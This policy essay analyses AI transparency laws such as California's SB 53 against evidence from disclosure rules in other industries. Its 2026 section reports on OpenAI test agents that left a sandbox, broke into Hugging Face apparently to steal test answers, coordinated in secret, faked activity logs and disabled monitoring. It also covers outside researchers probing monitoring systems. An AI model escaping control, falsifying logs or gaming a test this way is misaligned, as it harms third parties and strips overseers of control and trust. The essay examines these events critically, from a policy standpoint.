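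The race already appears intense. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly believe they can't safely slow it on their own and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint. If developers are already working at full speed, news of a rival's breakthrough can't make them work much faster.

But developers can also gain time by taking less care, and they could still take less than they do now. Maheshwari and colleagues write that companies use the period before release for safety testing, evaluation and further development. A company that spends six weeks on this work could cut it to three if it learned that a competitor was about to release a better model. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the company's safety level is still above zero, so news of a rival's progress can still reduce it.

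Kokotajlo's point about spying is also stronger for governments than for companies. A large intelligence service may already know what an American company has built, but a smaller domestic competitor may not, and it could learn something new from a published score. Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of AGI projects will want secrecy partly because they fear that publicity would make competitors race harder. If he is right about that fear, these leaders don't share his view that their rivals are already going as fast as they can.

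## When disclosure has changed behaviour in other industries

Sceptics predict that few people will respond to disclosures strongly enough to outweigh what a developer gains by hurrying. Restaurants, mines, chemical plants and hospitals have had to publish safety information for decades, and economists have measured some of the effects.

### From publication to a change in conduct

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen disclosure policies and found that such policies were often ineffective or even counterproductive. An earlier paper from the same group, *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), explains why. A law must first make an organisation publish new information. Users, such as customers or investors, must then notice the information, take it into account and act differently. Finally, the organisation must notice how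 its users have responded, understand why, and change its own conduct. If any of these steps fails, the organisation's conduct does not change.

Users tend to ignore information unless it helps them get something they already want, reaches them when they are making the choice, and makes sense to them. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window does all three. Safety sheets on hazardous chemicals mostly don't, because workers see them only after taking the job and could understand only about 60 percent of their contents.

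Users can also respond in ways that legislators didn't intend. Congress required nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight, so they counted calories and ignored saturated fat. For this reason Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective. They rated eight American systems:

| Rating | What organisations disclose | What happened |
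|---|---|---|
| Highly effective | Company finances | Investors rely on the reports, and managers watch how investors react |
| Highly effective | Restaurant hygiene grades | Diners favoured cleaner restaurants |
| Highly effective | Mortgage lending by race, gender, income and area | Campaigners put pressure on banks, and regulators consulted the data before approving mergers |
| Moderately effective | Nutrition in packaged food | Some shoppers changed their habits, and companies added healthier versions of existing products |
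| Moderately effective | Toxic chemical releases | Legislators and regulators responded, but home buyers didn't |
| Moderately effective | Hazardous chemicals at work | Some employers switched to safer substances, but few workers used the information |
| Ineffective | Hospital safety | Few patients knew about the reports or used them |
| Ineffective | Plant closings, 60 days ahead | Workers had little time to find other jobs, and employers rarely changed their plans |

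Ordinary consumers did little in several of these cases. The pressure on banks came from campaigners and regulators, who had the time to study the data and some power over the banks.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, are much more pessimistic. They found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois, and reviewed research on whether such rules work. They conclude that the rules generally fail, because success requires legislators, companies and readers to do a long series of things they are unlikely to manage. They also argue that disclosure can displace better regulation. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

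They mainly criticise the standard form that a company hands to an inexperienced person facing an unfamiliar decision, such as a mortgage or a cancer operation. The likely readers of an AI safety framework are researchers, journalists, corporate buyers and rival developers, who can understand a technical document. The objection that disclosure overwhelms its readers is therefore weaker for frontier AI, but the objection that too many things have to go right still applies in full.

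### Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving restaurants a grade card to display in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but publicising the results this way was new. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie combined inspection results, tax records and hospital admissions to see what changed.

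Restaurants' revenue did not depend on their hygiene scores until hygiene grade cards were introduced. After that, a restaurant with an A earned 5 percent more on average than it would have with a B. Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent.

The hospital figure mattered because inspectors might have become more lenient once a bad grade could drive away a restaurant's customers. Jin and Leslie used the fall in illness to argue that kitchens really had become cleaner. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data to 1983–2009 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began. Illness then fell across the region as the outbreak faded. The original method gives the same "effect" in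 neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but acknowledged that the decline was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue or inspection results, so the evidence that diners responded is unaffected. The evidence that restaurants became cleaner is now weaker, because lenient inspectors could again explain some of the rise in scores. The Transparency Policy Project notes that Ho's other research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Newer evidence favours grading, though. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports a study in which the city's salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state after grading began.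 Other changes in the city could account for part of that fall.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted grading after the Los Angeles study appeared, usually before such doubts surfaced. Officials or commentators cited the 20 percent figure in 61 percent of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

The best evidence for disclosure comes from American mines. After an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in April 2010, Congress required publicly traded mine owners to include their safety violations in their financial reports. They also had to announce within four business days any "imminent danger order", which an inspector issues for a particularly serious hazard. The safety regulator already published all of this information on its website, but the law put it in front of investors.

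*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines belonging to the affected companies with other mines, before and after the change. Safety citations at the affected companies' mines fell by 11 percent relative to the other mines, injuries by 13 percent, and labour productivity by about 0.9 percent. Public anger over the disaster might have affected listed companies more than others, so the researchers also looked at an earlier safety law, which followed similar accidents in 2006 and applied to all mines, and found no difference in how the two groups had responded.

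Investors seem to have applied some of the pressure. A company's share price fell by an average of 0.41 percent when it announced an imminent danger order. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds' holdings in the company fell more than twice as much after such an announcement as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website. Funds that advertised socially responsible investment reacted most strongly.

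This is encouraging for AI transparency because the pressure came from people who weren't themselves in danger. The losses could also be large. For a developer worth $500 billion, a 0.41 percent fall in the share price would reduce its market value by about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

However, mine citations come from government inspectors, who visit underground mines at least four times a year. Their orders can lead to fines or closures, so shareholders can read a citation as a sign that they may lose money. Under the American state laws, by contrast, AI developers write their own reports and officials can't halt a release. Investors might even welcome news that a developer had shortened its tests, if it meant revenue would arrive sooner.

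### Better figures without better conduct

In 1986, after a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which required American manufacturers to publish how many pounds of each toxic chemical every factory released. Some large companies promised drastic cuts almost a year before the first figures came out, and reported releases fell substantially over the next decade.

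Fung and colleagues nevertheless rate the inventory as only moderately effective, because part of the reported decline did not come from polluting less. Some companies changed how they estimated their releases, and others replaced a listed chemical with an unlisted one that may have been more toxic. Newspapers also ranked the "worst polluters" by weight, which is a poor guide to danger, and this encouraged managers to reduce total pounds instead of the releases most likely to hurt people. Share prices fell after the first reports, but there was little sign of a lasting market response and no apparent effect on house prices.

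Reports on heart surgery did more damage. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for bypass operations in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but only using what was in the records. A surgeon could therefore protect a good rating by declining to operate on patients who were visibly frailer than their records suggested.

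*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this behaviour among elderly patients from 1987 to 1994, using other states for comparison. Earlier studies had examined only patients who had the operation, and some had found dramatic improvements. This study also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, because hospitals choose whom to operate on but have little control over who arrives as an emergency. After the reports began, surgeons performed more bypass operations, but on healthier patients. Patients were better matched to hospitals, but costs rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest. The paper concludes that the reports did harm, at least in the short run. It also cites a survey in which 63 percent of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

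### Concrete prices in Denmark

In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help buyers find better deals. Within a year, prices rose 15 to 20 percent. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) attributes the rise to weaker competition between the producers. Previously, a company could win an order with a secret discount. Once rivals could see and match its prices, it had little to gain by discounting.

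This hurt concrete buyers, but it is evidence for the repeated-play argument. Skipping a safety test is like giving a secret discount, because a company gains less from it if rivals can find out and respond.

Current AI laws give rivals much less information to act on. The Danish authority published exact figures for a standard product, whereas each AI developer describes its safety practices in its own words.

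### Why AI safety is hard to measure and easy to game

Disclosure is most likely to work when four conditions hold. First, people can compare organisations using a simple measure. Second, the people using it would suffer the harm themselves or have another strong reason to care, as the mining investors did. Third, they can switch to an alternative. Fourth, the organisation can't improve the measure without improving its conduct.

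Frontier AI has no simple measure of safety. SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular tests, so two developers can report results for biological-weapons risk that nobody can compare. Outside evaluators could run the same tests on every model and publish a grade. But a grade needs broad agreement about what counts as safe, and AI doesn't yet have that the way restaurant kitchens do.

Developers can also game the results, and tests for dangerous capabilities make this unusually easy because a model looks safer when its testers don't try very hard. If one developer gives experts two weeks to get dangerous instructions out of a model and another gives them two days, the second may well report the more reassuring result, even if the models are equally dangerous. It can do this without lying, just as a surgeon can improve their reported results by turning away frail patients.

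*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three fallacies in laws about AI training data, such as California's AB 2013. Its argument also applies to safety disclosures.

The "specification gap" is the mismatch between a law's purpose and the information it requires. People who want to know whether a developer trained a model on their personal data need a way to search the training data, but AB 2013 requires only a general summary of it. Similarly, readers of a transparency report need to know how hard the testers tried in order to judge whether a model is safe enough, and a summary of results may not include that.

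The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Nutrition labels, which reformers often hold up as a model for AI, have this problem. Shen and colleagues point out that regulators found in 1994 that 48 percent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The Food and Drug Administration later gave up random sampling, and it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Among the AI laws, AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. SB 53 does better by giving the job to the Attorney General, and Illinois's audits should narrow the gap further.

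Finally, an "impact gap" arises when accurate disclosure doesn't lead to better behaviour. When American law began to require labels for the allergen sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies risked less by over-reporting it than by leaving it off the label. A cautious AI developer might likewise list every conceivable risk, which would protect it from accusations of concealment but make the serious risks harder to find.

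### Who could respond to an AI developer's disclosures

**Customers** can easily switch between models, but most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a poorly tested model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million, or just over one cent for each of the world's eight billion people. A customer who finds the model slightly better or cheaper than its rivals has no selfish reason to give it up.

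Business customers care about some kinds of safety, and they may read transparency reports only for those, much as some dieters read nutrition labels only for the calories. A bank wants a model that won't leak its data or put security flaws in its software, and it may read a report closely to check for these problems. But a model can serve the bank well and still help a stranger make a pathogen. Customers may therefore reward developers for safety that protects the customer but not the public.

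Investors have more at stake than a typical customer. A large pension fund owns shares across the economy, so it would lose heavily in a disaster that damaged many industries. It also has analysts who can read technical documents. But shareholders can't lose more on their stake in a developer than they invested, however much damage its model does, and they share in the profits from an early release. At companies where the founders control the votes, such as Meta, unhappy shareholders can do little except sell.

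An insurer that covers a developer's liability has reason to care about harm to strangers, because it may have to pay for that harm. It can also refuse cover until it sees the test results, so it doesn't have to rely on public documents. But insurers set premiums from records of past losses, and there is no such record for AI catastrophes. They also cap payouts. If the cap is $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so its premium won't reflect the largest risks.

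Employees may be the readers best placed to act on AI disclosures. AI researchers can understand a rival's safety framework, and because they are scarce, many could move to the company that wrote it. The workers in the chemical-hazard studies struggled with the technical language and had little choice about where to work. Losing its best staff over a weak framework would quickly hurt a developer. Still, many employees own shares in their company and so gain when it moves fast, and those who care most about safety may already have chosen their employer on that basis.

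Courts can act on behalf of people who never bought the product. They don't need a simple measure either, because they can hear experts and order a company to hand over its internal records. A published framework could also be evidence against the developer. But someone usually has to be injured first and then prove that the model contributed to the injury. The prospect of a lawsuit can also make disclosure worse. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may prefer the small penalty for an incomplete summary of its training data to the copyright claims that a full summary would bring. A developer deciding how candidly to describe a dangerous model faces a similar choice.

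### The argument for a race to the top

Supporters of transparency hope that these pressures will produce a "race to the top", a phrase Dario Amodei has long used for Anthropic's strategy. In such a race, one company adopts a safety practice and gains a better reputation with staff, customers and officials, and its rivals copy the practice to keep up. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable documents within eight months, although no law required them to.

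A disclosure law could strengthen this process by requiring every large developer to take part and penalising false claims. Representative Don Beyer's AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in March 2026, would go further towards a common measure by having the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure requirements for the largest models. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), Beyer speaks mainly of giving the public some insight into how companies train and test their models, while Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, says transparency gives companies an incentive to "race to the top".

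Bores argues from New York's experience with cybersecurity. The state introduced security requirements for financial companies in 2017 and extended data-security duties to other businesses in 2019. Companies that handle consumers' data must take reasonable precautions and report breaches, and the Attorney General has won cases against those that didn't. Bores says that New Yorkers' data is safer as a result, and that Wall Street did not move away. But these laws, like the RAISE Act as he first proposed it, set a minimum standard as well as requiring disclosure. His example is therefore a good argument for that version of the Act, but a weaker one for the law New York enacted.

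The race-to-the-top argument could hold even if only a few experts, rather than millions of customers, read safety frameworks, as long as developers feared what those experts might find. Developers might then improve before anyone complained, as the chemical companies promised to do. This pressure could work well for precautions that cost little. Mine owners reduced injuries by 13 percent while losing less than 1 percent of their productivity, and an AI developer might hire more testers or improve its security under similar pressure.

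The race between developers, however, is largely about expensive precautions, such as holding back a finished model for months. None of the studies from other industries shows that disclosure alone persuaded companies to accept such costs. Rivals can also copy only the visible part of a safety practice, by publishing a framework that never requires them to delay a release.

Disclosure systems can improve over time. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, Mary Graham, who co-wrote *Full Disclosure*, writes that American financial reporting began in the 1930s without a standard format and left out banks and railroads. Felix Frankfurter, an adviser to President Roosevelt, called it "a modest first installment". It grew stronger as investors came to rely on it, accountants and rating agencies built businesses around it, and Congress tightened the rules after successive crises. Graham warns that such improvements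 can take years or decades. That is slow compared with AI development, where companies decide every few months how long to test a new model.

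## What the laws brought to light in 2026, and what they missed

Developers of large AI models had become less open by the time SB 53 took effect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on whether they disclose 100 things about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, a few weeks before the law's duties began. Changes to the index may explain some of the fall, because the 2025 edition added questions about data collection, usage and monitoring, and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and the leading American developers scored in the middle.

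Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. SB 53 requires little disclosure about any of these, so a developer could comply fully and still score badly. The law applies a narrower test of whether a large developer publishes the required documents and follows its own framework.

On 10 August, seven months into the law's first year, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

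### OpenAI's missing risk ratings

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, checked OpenAI's documents against each other. In May 2026, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirement. In it, the company said it would assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier would commit the company to particular safeguards.

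OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gave tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project concluded OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer framework explains how its practices correspond to specific regulations. Under the older one, OpenAI had given Astra the highest rating for cyberattacks, "critical", which means the model can carry out advanced attacks by itself. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

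OpenAI might have assigned the tiers without publishing them. That would answer the charge that it ignored its own framework, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report. Nobody has tested either point in court. If a court found one violation for each release, OpenAI could pay at most $3 million.

This episode is the clearest case in 2026 of SB 53 working as its supporters intended. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit with no special access, compared two public documents, found a gap between them and got a public answer from OpenAI within two weeks of Astra's release. However, it could do this only because OpenAI had made a precise commitment, and other companies' lawyers may conclude that vague frameworks are safer.

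### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had a recent reason to rate its models for the risk of loss of control. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems without human direction. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the attack came from its own agents.

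OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more powerful, unreleased model. Researchers switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public product and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call it the first known cyber incident that AI systems carried out autonomously before their developer had released them to the public.

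In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had cooperated through message boards. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, then published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and about 700 had joined the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. They had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

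The direct damage was small. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, which is consistent with that finding if it meant its own customers. The failure of oversight was more serious. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, although it has also acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May.

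The METR and Redwood investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore learned a lot about what the agents did but little about what OpenAI's managers knew.

Most of what outsiders learned in 2026 about OpenAI's loss of control over its agents came from sources other than SB 53:

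| What came out | How it came out | Did SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents had broken into Hugging Face | The victim's announcement, then OpenAI's | No, according to state officials |
| The agents had coordinated and faked logs | OpenAI staff, then METR and Redwood with OpenAI's permission | No |
| Agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters, in early September | No |
| OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | OpenAI's admission to the Attorney General's investigators | No |
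| OpenAI's system cards gave no risk tiers | The Midas Project, from OpenAI's published documents | Yes, it required the framework and the reports |

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

### Why California did not count the attack as a reportable incident

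Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. That leaves the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls.

Arnold and Llerena divide this category into three conditions and find none of them clearly met. First, the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, one could argue that the agents had only used every available means to finish their task, because no public report showed whether they had tried to hide anything. Second, the deception must not occur in a test designed to provoke it. This condition was probably met, since OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking inside a sandbox,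 not an attack on a real company. Third, the event must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because a break-in that injured nobody and cost little falls far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

The METR and Redwood findings considerably weaken the first doubt, because agents that fake their activity logs are hiding something from the people who read those logs. Whether the incident met the third condition is still open to argument, but there is a reasonable case that it did. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from an unsupervised cyberattack and from a model that evades its developer's control, and the agents did both without being told to. Someone who had thought such behaviour unlikely would have good reason to raise their estimate of the risk. But almost every improvement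 in a model's abilities raises the risk a little, so if any increase were enough to meet the condition, it would exclude almost nothing.

Arnold and Llerena describe a deeper chicken-and-egg problem with the wording. Officials need information to judge whether an event shows deception or increased risk, but SB 53 requires a company to report only after it has made that judgement itself. The New York and Illinois laws use the same four categories, so they would have had the same problem with this incident.

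A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to capture every security breach at an AI company. An agency that received a report of every stolen password would struggle to find the serious cases. But this argument applies better to ordinary breaches than to an attack by a developer's own escaped models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that SB 1047's mandatory audits and other safety duties could have helped prevent such losses of control. Both claims are speculative because SB 1047 never took effect.

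Even a report under SB 53 would have contained little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualified. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have needed to know:

- how hard the sandbox was to escape;
- what instructions and incentives the agents had;
- how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and to stop it;
- whether there had been earlier warnings;
- when and with what safeguards testing would resume.

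A legally required report might also have come later and reached fewer people than OpenAI's voluntary public announcement on 21 July. If the 15-day period had started with Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, OpenAI would have had until the end of the month to file a report, which would have been confidential. But OpenAI's announcement came after a victim had already made the attack public. No victim announced the hijacking of the German website, and it stayed out of public view for about four months.

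### From a request for stronger rules to a lawsuit

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law, becoming the first major developer to call for changes to it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

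OpenAI proposes a narrow definition of a serious incident, which covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The break-in at Hugging Face would qualify. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, but an event confined to the company's own systems would not qualify. Such internal events may be the most useful warnings for a company worried about models that disable their own monitoring.

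The request fits the Careful/Fast game. After July, OpenAI was going to spend more on secure testing no matter what the law required, and a rule that imposed the same costs on its rivals would reduce its disadvantage. The proposal can still be a good one despite this motive, since a developer in a prisoner's dilemma should want a rule that binds everyone.

OpenAI also showed a brief sign of restraint. In August, it announced that Astra had reached OpenAI's critical threshold for cyberattacks and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). It released Astra in early September. A capability test and a recent embarrassment led to the pause, and there is no evidence that SB 53 caused it.

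California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, and his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued the company on 16 November.

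The first page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance statute, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The page does not cite SB 53. California could have used both of the cited laws even if it had never regulated AI. However, the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, and one of the complaint's allegations, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, resembles a breach of SB 53.

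Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. He rejects the idea that "rogue" AI systems ran out of control, and blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is in effect an allegation about the AI race.

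Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta alleges that it refused to give details of the full set. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports his claim that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

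OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him describing an "extensive and transparent effort" since the incident. He pointed to detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to.

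Bonta seeks a small penalty for each violation, $2,500 per defendant. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. Bonta also wants court orders that make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls illegal and change those practices. Such orders could make fast, careless testing unprofitable or impossible. The case therefore somewhat supports the view that courts can change a developer's incentives, but its outcome is uncertain, and it began with a victim's discovery.

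The suit may also discourage candour. Bonta uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including its October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. A rival that saw OpenAI publish its failures and then get sued could reasonably decide to publish less. A broader reporting duty would help, because being honest would no longer expose a company to more scrutiny than its competitors.

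### Three dismissed researchers and an unprotected channel

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

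SB 53 may offer these safety researchers little help. They could well count as covered employees if their work included assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but the law protects only disclosures to certain officials and colleagues. METR is a private nonprofit, so SB 53 would not cover a disclosure made only to METR, however serious the danger.

But if any of the three had also raised a qualifying concern with a manager or an official, and that report probably contributed to that person's dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed that person anyway. To do so, it could point to a real breach of its information policies.

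Whoever is right about the facts, the case exposes a gap in SB 53, which neither requires developers to let outside evaluators in nor protects employees who speak to them. A company can therefore decide which evaluators to admit, what they may examine and how its staff may talk to them. This matters because outside evaluators supplied much of the public evidence about the Hugging Face attack, and they depend on employees to explain what they are looking at.

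### The models that rivals and the public cannot see

Developers' internal use of their own models matters more to the race than almost anything in a system card, because that is where automated AI research happens. Suppose two developers sell equally good models. One uses a tenth of its computing power to run AI agents that work on its next model, and the other uses half. Their transparency reports could look the same, but the second may have a much better model a year later. It may also be taking much greater risks if nobody has time to check the agents' work.

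Developers have revealed a little about how they use their own models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used Mythos widely within the company late in the model's development, and that its staff reported becoming four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. The companies chose what to reveal, and the figures are not comparable between companies.

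SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European Code specifies what information about internal use developers should disclose. They propose a list that includes how much computing power goes to internal models, how long agents work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested its models' ability to fool its monitors.

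Arnold and Llerena argue that companies have a reason to assess risk less often or less rigorously if they must report only when they carry out an assessment and no law sets a minimum standard for it. SB 53 comes close to creating this incentive. It requires companies to summarize "any assessment" of internal risk, and although their frameworks must cover that risk, they decide how thorough the assessments will be.

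Outside reviewers can find problems that a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, at Anthropic's invitation, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the company's systems for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new weaknesses. Anthropic could hardly have disclosed these weaknesses in a summary for a state office, because it had not found them itself.

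There is good reason to keep some of this from rivals. The same paper warns that if a developer announced a large shift of computing power towards internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own automated research. A developer might also reveal, long before release, that it had begun training a new model. Armstrong and colleagues describe these dangers of publicising a narrow lead in their model. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend giving the public high-level summaries and sharing sensitive details only with regulators and trusted outsiders. They suggest that companies update their internal models' test scores at every major upgrade or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

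Confidential reporting protects against that danger but gives up the main benefit of openness in a repeated game, because developers can't respond to rivals' conduct they never see. Its value depends on what the officials who receive the reports can do. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services cannot halt a project or demand safer testing. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, although the federal government is usually better placed to deal with a threat to national security. The public cannot know whether OpenAI's summaries before July mentioned a risk that agents might escape, and Hugging Face received no warning.

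### Why trade-secret redactions are hard to challenge

Developers may also remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examined this exemption in draft bills from California and three other states shortly before SB 53 became law. Almost any information can be a trade secret if the company keeps it confidential and the secrecy gives it commercial value. This covers model designs, training data, computing power, research ideas, knowledge of what doesn't work, and even the fact that a company is pursuing or has achieved a particular capability.

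Information legally counts as a trade secret because a competitor could use it, and this is also the information that would change the competitor's decisions. The trade secret exemption therefore tends to remove the facts most relevant to the race and leave general descriptions that a rival could have guessed.

Redacting commercial information can also remove safety information. Hattingh gives the example of a company that invents a very efficient way to test its models, which competitors could copy if they knew the basic idea. The company could lawfully redact the entire procedure, and readers could not judge whether the test was any good. A company might also redact something embarrassing because it could arguably be a trade secret. Courts usually settle such questions only when someone sues, so in the meantime the company's own view prevails.

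SB 53 provides no procedure for contesting a redaction. By contrast, federal rules on hazardous chemicals let officials challenge a company's claim to secrecy, and members of the public can ask them to do so. Hattingh doubts that an auditor could fill the gap, because one chosen by the developer may have neither the expertise nor the interest to argue over what counts as a secret. The OpenAI investigation suggests that even officials with subpoenas can have trouble, since Bonta complains of receiving redacted copies.

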